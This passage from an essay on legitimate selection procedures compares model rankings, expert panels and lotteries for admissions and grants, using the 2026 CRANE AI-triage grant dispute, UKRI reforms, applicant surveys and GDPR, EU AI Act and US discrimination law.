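Successful applicants may also miss the feeling that they earned their places, though the philosopher Michael Sandel thinks they would be better off without it. Minding the Campus quotes his proposal that a university like Harvard reject applicants who are unlikely to do well and draw 2,000 from those who remain, perhaps 20,000 to 30,000 of more than 40,000. Each qualified applicant would have about a 7% to 10% chance of admission. He told the Star Tribune that this would ease competitive pressure and remind winners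 and losers how much luck admission already involves. He told Times Higher Education that a university could instead admit half its class by lottery and see how those students did, which is close to what Dutch medical schools did after 2000.

For C, D and E, Sandel's argument is convincing. If C gets the last place because of a lead of 0.02, she has little reason to believe she earned it and D did not. Still, ten Cate reports that applicants generally prefer selection and find it hard to accept a rejection they could not control. The argument is weaker for A, whom every model selects and whose record is a good reason to choose her. Sandel could reply that A's record also owes much to luck, such as her family and school. That may be a reason for A to be modest, but a university can accept it and still want the applicant most likely to do well. To teach A the same lesson, the university would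 have to enter her in a much larger draw than uncertainty about C, D and E can justify.

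## Explaining and defending the decision

However the department fills its last place, it has to explain the result to the people it turns down, and some may object. CRANE, a British cybersecurity research network led by the University of Oxford, faced such objections in autumn 2026. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of UKRI, funds the network, and Tech Monitor puts its budget at £6 million.

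### The CRANE dispute

In June, CRANE (2026) invited proposals for pilot projects of up to £50,000 each, from a total of about £580,000. It told applicants that it might use AI tools in "initial assessment", but that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and an award panel would decide the final ranking.

On 25 September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported academics' dismay that AI had rejected half of the proposals before any person read them. Ten days later, its *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE had promised to review all the applications again. In early December, CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page listed the call as closed and mentioned neither the AI triage nor the new review.

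Both news reports of the complaint emphasise the lack of human involvement rather than any mistakes or arbitrary choices by the tool. The call for proposals helps to explain why. It warned applicants about AI, but it also said that reviewers would be accountable, so readers would expect each proposal to have a reviewer. Half the proposals were rejected at the initial assessment, and that decision was final.

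CRANE had other warnings. The Innovation and Research Caucus' *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (2025), written to advise UKRI, recommended AI for pre-screening and classifying applications but not for peer review or final funding decisions. UKRI's stricter policy, *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, allows assessors to use generative AI only to polish the language of their reviews and forbids them to enter any part of an application into it. That policy covers UKRI's competitions, but CRANE ran its own call and promised only to follow norms "broadly consistent with EPSRC practice", so it may not have broken a rule.

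Nobody has published evidence that CRANE's tool rejected the wrong proposals, but using AI to reject half of them clearly risks mistakes. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* tested six models on 2,267 British proposals. The best model's scores, averaged over ten runs, correlated at 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, rejecting the bottom half by that model's scores would remove about 35% of the proposals in the reviewers' top fifth, compared with 50% if half were rejected at random. All six were fairly small open-weight models, so a stronger one might do better, and reviewers make mistakes too. The paper suggests using such scores to help find the weakest proposals, which is a much narrower use than rejecting half.

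The Spanish foundation La Caixa uses AI in that narrower way and has people check the results. According to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, the foundation's tool flagged 122 of 714 biomedical proposals in 2025 as unlikely to succeed. Two human reviewers checked those proposals and returned 46 of them (38%) to consideration. Those 46 were not necessarily good enough to fund, but without the check they would have had no chance.

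CRANE's choices were probably partly arbitrary too. Suppose a second tool is just as accurate and its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the first tool's. If each rejects its bottom half, a third of the proposals the first rejects would pass the second.

Each complaint calls for a different remedy. A better tool reduces errors, and averaging several tools reduces arbitrariness, but neither puts a person in charge, and nor would a lottery at the same stage. Germany's Freiraum programme, for example, rejects most applicants by lot before any expert judges their ideas, but they know this in advance and write only a short outline. CRANE's applicants wrote up to 4,000 words and expected reviewers to assess them. An institution can therefore defend the absence of a person more easily if it announces this beforehand and asks applicants for little work.

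Repeating the review for everybody was right, because reviewing only the rejected half would have meant that two groups of proposals competed for the same money under different procedures. But CRANE had planned for projects to start between October and December, so even the strongest applicants may have to wait.

### UKRI's promise of human judgement

Two weeks before the CRANE story broke, UKRI (2026) announced eight changes to its own grant assessment. It receives very large numbers of applications for some schemes and wants to cut processing times by at least half by 2031. Its chief executive, Ian Chapman, promised to keep "expert human judgement at the heart of every decision". But one of the eight changes is to explore AI-assisted assessment, starting with a trial that compares AI's conclusions on past applications with UKRI's actual decisions.

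No one can lose a grant in a trial on past applications, so it is a much safer start than CRANE's. But it measures agreement with earlier panels, so a model that matched every past decision would also have copied those that depended on who happened to be on the panel. UKRI could learn more by giving a sample of applications to a second panel and checking whether the model agrees with either panel as often as the two panels agree with each other.

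Human judgement can also mean several things. UKRI will test initial triage by its own staff, who may reject applications without expert review. It will also limit the number of applications for some schemes, often by capping how many each university can submit. Salmon (2026) explains in *The challenges of grant assessment reform* that such limits shift the choice to universities, which may have less experience of selection. People make the decision in both cases, but a researcher whose university doesn't put her forward gets no decision from UKRI and so has nothing to appeal against.

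### What makes a selection legitimate

Calling a selection legitimate can mean that people accept it or that it is morally justified. People may accept a biased procedure because nobody has told them how it works, or resent a careful one because they lost. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan discuss both meanings in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning. Four conditions summarize much of their discussion: the selector has the authority to decide, uses relevant criteria, gives reasons and allows people to challenge the result.

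A defense of the decision should first establish who had the authority to choose the criteria, because good criteria are not enough if the wrong person chose them. For British research grants, a legal rule called the Haldane principle settles part of this question. The National Audit Office explains in *UK Research and Innovation providing support through grants* (2025) that, under this principle, decisions on research projects are best taken after an evaluation of their quality and likely impact, which in practice independent experts lead. A draw among proposals that experts have already found equally good fits the principle fairly well, but a draw before any evaluation is harder to reconcile with it.

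Automation can transfer authority without anyone noticing. The chapter describes Danielle Citron's warning that programmers who turn a vague policy into software have to fill its gaps, and so make policy themselves. In the department, whoever sets the accuracy margin for the models helps decide who enters the draw. The admissions committee should therefore approve that margin, even if an analyst proposes it.

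The second condition seems to count against lotteries. A coach who picks runners by the colour of their shoes is arbitrary even if he does it consistently, because the colour has nothing to do with winning races. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan regard coin tosses as arbitrary in the same way. They think we would not tolerate an employer or admissions officer who decided by flipping a coin, because this fails to respect the people affected and how serious the decision is.

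Their objection is convincing if the department uses a coin in place of an assessment, such as an interview that would probably have separated C, D and E. It is much weaker if the department has assessed all three, found no relevant difference it can rely on, and then drawn lots. Shoe colour would be no better than a lottery as a tie-breaker, because applicants could prepare for it and it may favour some groups.

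An institution can also settle ties with a further criterion. CRANE's call allowed its panel to resolve ties in favour of early-career researchers. This criterion gives the losing candidate a reason for the decision, and a funder has good grounds to support people at the start of their careers. But it does not help when both candidates are early-career, and unlike a draw, it always disadvantages the same group.

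The chapter rejects the defence that people's minds are as hard to inspect as models. It cites Katherine Strandburg's argument that institutions demand reasons from officials because human deciders are inscrutable and prone to bias. A model does have one advantage over officials, because its developers must state the outcome it predicts. By contrast, Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang found that American housing authorities gave veterans priority over households with especially heavy rents, and that the reasons were hard to discover afterwards.

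The chapter also shows why people need a way to challenge a result. An assessor for a care programme recorded that a man had no foot problems, which was true only because he was an amputee. A caseworker could have seen that this was absurd, but the software had no field for noting it. An applicant may have the same problem if a form records low grades but has no room to mention the illness that caused them.

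### What D can be told

Suppose D loses the last place. The table gives a truthful one-sentence notice for each procedure and the points that D could then contest.

| Procedure | Notice to D | What D can contest |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by the averaged models | "We estimated your chance of finishing the degree at 62% and gave the last place to someone at 64%, although this difference is too small to show which of you is stronger." | Wrong or missing records, the outcome predicted, the features used, the accuracy of the models |
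| Panel | "Two lecturers compared your application with two others of similar strength and preferred another applicant's preparation in mathematics, although a different panel might have chosen you." | Factual mistakes, conflicts of interest, reasons outside the published criteria |
| Equal draw | "You and two other applicants qualified for a draw for the last place because we could not reliably separate you, and you lost with a one-in-three chance." | Who entered, the odds, the conduct of the draw |

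Few institutions would send the first notice. They would more likely write that the competition was strong and D was unsuccessful, which is true but hides the weakness of the decision. If the department is unwilling to tell D that it rejected him over a difference it doesn't trust, it should reconsider using the ranking in such cases.

The panel's notice is the most useful to D, who could take another mathematics course and apply again. But its last clause matters, because D might improve his mathematics and then meet a panel that cares more about laboratory work. AI-written applications may make panels' reasons weaker still. Geraint Rees says in Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* that panels could once claim to separate excellent ideas from merely good ones, but that AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) are making this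 claim "increasingly hollow".

D learns least about how to improve from the lottery notice, but no other panel or model would contradict it. F, who didn't reach the draw, needs a different notice: "You did not enter the draw because only one of our ten models placed you in the top three, and our published rule requires more than one." F can contest this notice in the same ways as a model's ranking, so adding a lottery does not remove the need to explain the models.

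CRANE could also have sent rejected applicants a truthful notice: "An AI tool rejected your proposal, along with about half of the others, before any person had read it." CRANE would probably have seen the problem if it had drafted this notice in June.

An appeal also needs a remedy. If D shows that the department entered a grade wrongly, the department can correct the score and rank the applicants again. If a lecturer had a conflict of interest, a new panel can read the files. CRANE's call described no appeal procedure, though CRANE promised in it to keep a record of its decisions until March 2030.

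A candidate wrongly left out of a lottery needs an unusual remedy. Suppose F proves after the draw that the department should have entered F with C, D and E. F lost only a one-in-four chance of a place, and repeating the draw could take the place from a blameless winner. The department can instead give F a one-in-four chance of an extra place, which adds a quarter of a place on average. It should announce this rule in advance and keep some spare places for appeals.

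### Whether people accept each procedure

Goldberg and colleagues cite surveys in which a majority of PhD-level scientists supported adding some randomness to grant funding based on peer review. These surveys asked about funding in general, and people may feel differently about their own rejection.

Liu and colleagues (2020), in *The Acceptability of Using a Lottery to Allocate Research Funding*, surveyed applicants for New Zealand's Explorer Grants, which are allocated by lottery. Of the 126 who replied, 63% approved of using a lottery for these grants and 25% opposed it. Only 40% wanted lotteries for other kinds of grant, and 37% opposed them. Applicants who had won a grant were more favourable than those who had not. Several respondents said they supported a partial lottery, in which the funder first removes ineligible applications and funds outstanding ones. Only 39% of the applicants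 replied, so the true level of support is uncertain.

The British Academy's experience suggests that some rejected applicants prefer a lottery because it makes rejection easier to explain. Its chief executive, Hetan Shah, told Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) that early-career academics felt more comfortable telling their departments they had been unsuccessful, because they could say they had passed the quality test and missed out in the draw. He called this evidence anecdotal. One reader commented below the article that the lottery made a mockery of applicants' hard work.

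If 60% of applicants pass the Academy's threshold and 18% win a grant, about 42 of every 82 rejected applicants have the consolation of knowing they passed. The other 40 learn that they failed, which an ordinary rejection letter might have left unclear. Any survey of rejected applicants should report the two groups separately.

Outside research, people seem to dislike drawing lots even when they consider it fair. In *Decisions by Coin Toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010), participants strongly opposed tossing a coin to settle dilemmas in which no argument favoured either option, even when they agreed that both people should have the same chance. They were especially opposed in matters of life and death. Keren and Teigen suggest that a coin seems to conflict with the decision-maker's personal responsibility. They also found that people objected less to the idea of a random choice than to an actual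 coin, and could accept a random device as a guard against partiality. The department should therefore explain both how the draw works and that it prevents favouritism.

People also judge algorithms differently depending on the task. In Min Kyung Lee's *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018), participants read about decisions made by either a manager or an algorithm. They found the two equally fair for mechanical tasks such as scheduling. For tasks they thought needed human skill, including hiring, they found the algorithm less fair and trusted it less. Attitudes may have shifted since then as people have become used to AI.

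These studies covered different people and different decisions, so they cannot show whether D would rather be rejected by a model, a panel or a draw. The department could ask its own applicants before they know their results, since afterwards their answers will depend partly on whether they were selected.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The law allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by other legislation or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the institution must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point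 of view and contest the decision.

An institution cannot avoid Article 22 by having an official approve whatever the model recommends. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily. In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case of February 2025, the same court held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a formula alone is not enough.

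Article 22 of the GDPR does not mention draws. A computer that draws from a list of applicants arguably makes an automated decision, because it processes personal data and determines who gets the place, whereas a committee that takes names from an urn does not. The GDPR therefore limits some draws without forbidding them. The department can have a named official check the entrants, confirm the result and hear objections. This official must be able to correct mistakes but must not replace the winner with somebody she prefers, since that would defeat the purpose of the draw.

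Britain has replaced Article 22 with rules from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. These allow significant automated decisions in more circumstances, with tighter limits when the decisions involve sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. People still have the right to be informed, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Whether these rights apply to CRANE depends partly on whether losing a pilot grant counts as significant. It may for early-career researchers, because the call allowed them to request their own salaries.

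The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they determine admission to education, filter job applications or evaluate job candidates. Its high-risk list does not include systems for awarding research grants. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep technical records and design for human oversight. Institutions that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them and tell applicants that the systems are being used. Anyone significantly affected by a resulting decision can also ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

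The Act originally set the high-risk duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for education and hiring. An institution should confirm which date applies to it before relying on the delay.

The AI Act does not cover the draw itself, because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and a program that picks a random number by a fixed rule does not do this. The models that decide who enters the draw are still high-risk systems, so adding a lottery does not exempt the department from the Act.

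American discrimination law generally permits draws. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from treating people differently because of race, sex, religion or national origin. It also prohibits practices that disproportionately exclude a group unless the employer can show that they are job-related and necessary. A draw that gives every entrant the same chance does neither to those entrants. Federal law even requires charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, to hold a lottery if they take certain federal grants and have more applicants than places.

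Discrimination law still applies to the threshold for entering a draw. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state used a written test to decide who could be considered for promotion. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with about 80% of white candidates. The state then promoted a larger share of its Black candidates than of its white ones, and argued that the final result was fair. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the people who failed the test were never considered for promotion. An employer that uses a biased model to choose entrants for a fair draw could lose for the same reason.

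An employer also takes a legal risk if it repeats a draw because it dislikes the winners' racial mix. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded promotion exam results because of their racial mix, without strong evidence that keeping them would break the law.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases about disproportionate effects, but workers can still bring them in court under Title VII. Students have less protection, because a 2001 Supreme Court decision requires private plaintiffs to prove intentional discrimination under the equivalent law for federally funded education.

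### Responsibility and the hidden threshold

Critics of lotteries can argue that a draw lets an institution avoid responsibility. If D complains, the department can reply that nobody chose to reject him. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan say that software already creates this problem, because it can seem that no one made the decision. Adding a random draw could make the problem worse.

The charge is partly right. People are responsible for holding the draw, its odds and the list of entrants, though not for the number that came up. A department is also responsible if it stops looking for evidence because a lottery is easier. The department should name the committee that approved the draw and list what it did first to separate the candidates, such as averaging its models and asking lecturers to read the files. D can then argue that the department should have done more.

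The more serious objection is that equal odds within the draw can distract people from an unequal threshold for entering it. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places, and the institution's models admit half of one group to the draw but only 30% of another.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 800 | 200 |
| Entered the draw | 400 | 60 |
| Won a place, on average | 87 | 13 |
| Success rate among entrants | 22% | 22% |
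| Success rate among all applicants | 10.9% | 6.5% |

If the institution publishes only the fourth row, the competition looks equal, even though an applicant from group Y is 60% as likely to be selected as one from group X. Under an old rule of thumb in American hiring, a ratio below 80% calls for a closer look. The gap doesn't prove bias, because the groups may differ in relevant preparation. But if students from group Y who only just reached the draw go on to do clearly better than similarly placed students from group X, the models have probably been underrating group Y.

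An institution can answer the charge by publishing the following:

1. The rule for entering the draw, the date on which it fixed the rule and the people who approved it.
2. The numbers from each group who applied, won a place outright, entered the draw, fell below the threshold and won.
3. The number who would have entered under a slightly stricter or looser rule.
4. The result of a check in which people read a random sample of the applications that the models excluded.

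The fourth item could have helped CRANE. Suppose reviewers read 30 of the rejected proposals, chosen at random, and find none worth funding. The institution can then be about 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the rejected proposals were worth funding. If the reviewers find six, the share is probably between 8% and 39%, and the institution should stop using the tool to reject proposals. The check takes little work compared with reviewing everything twice.

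The department has only eight applicants, so publishing its numbers by group would identify people. It could combine several years, or let an outside examiner inspect the full records and publish her conclusion. Disclosure also helps only if somebody can act on it, so F needs to be able to read the rule and to send an objection to someone who can change the decision.
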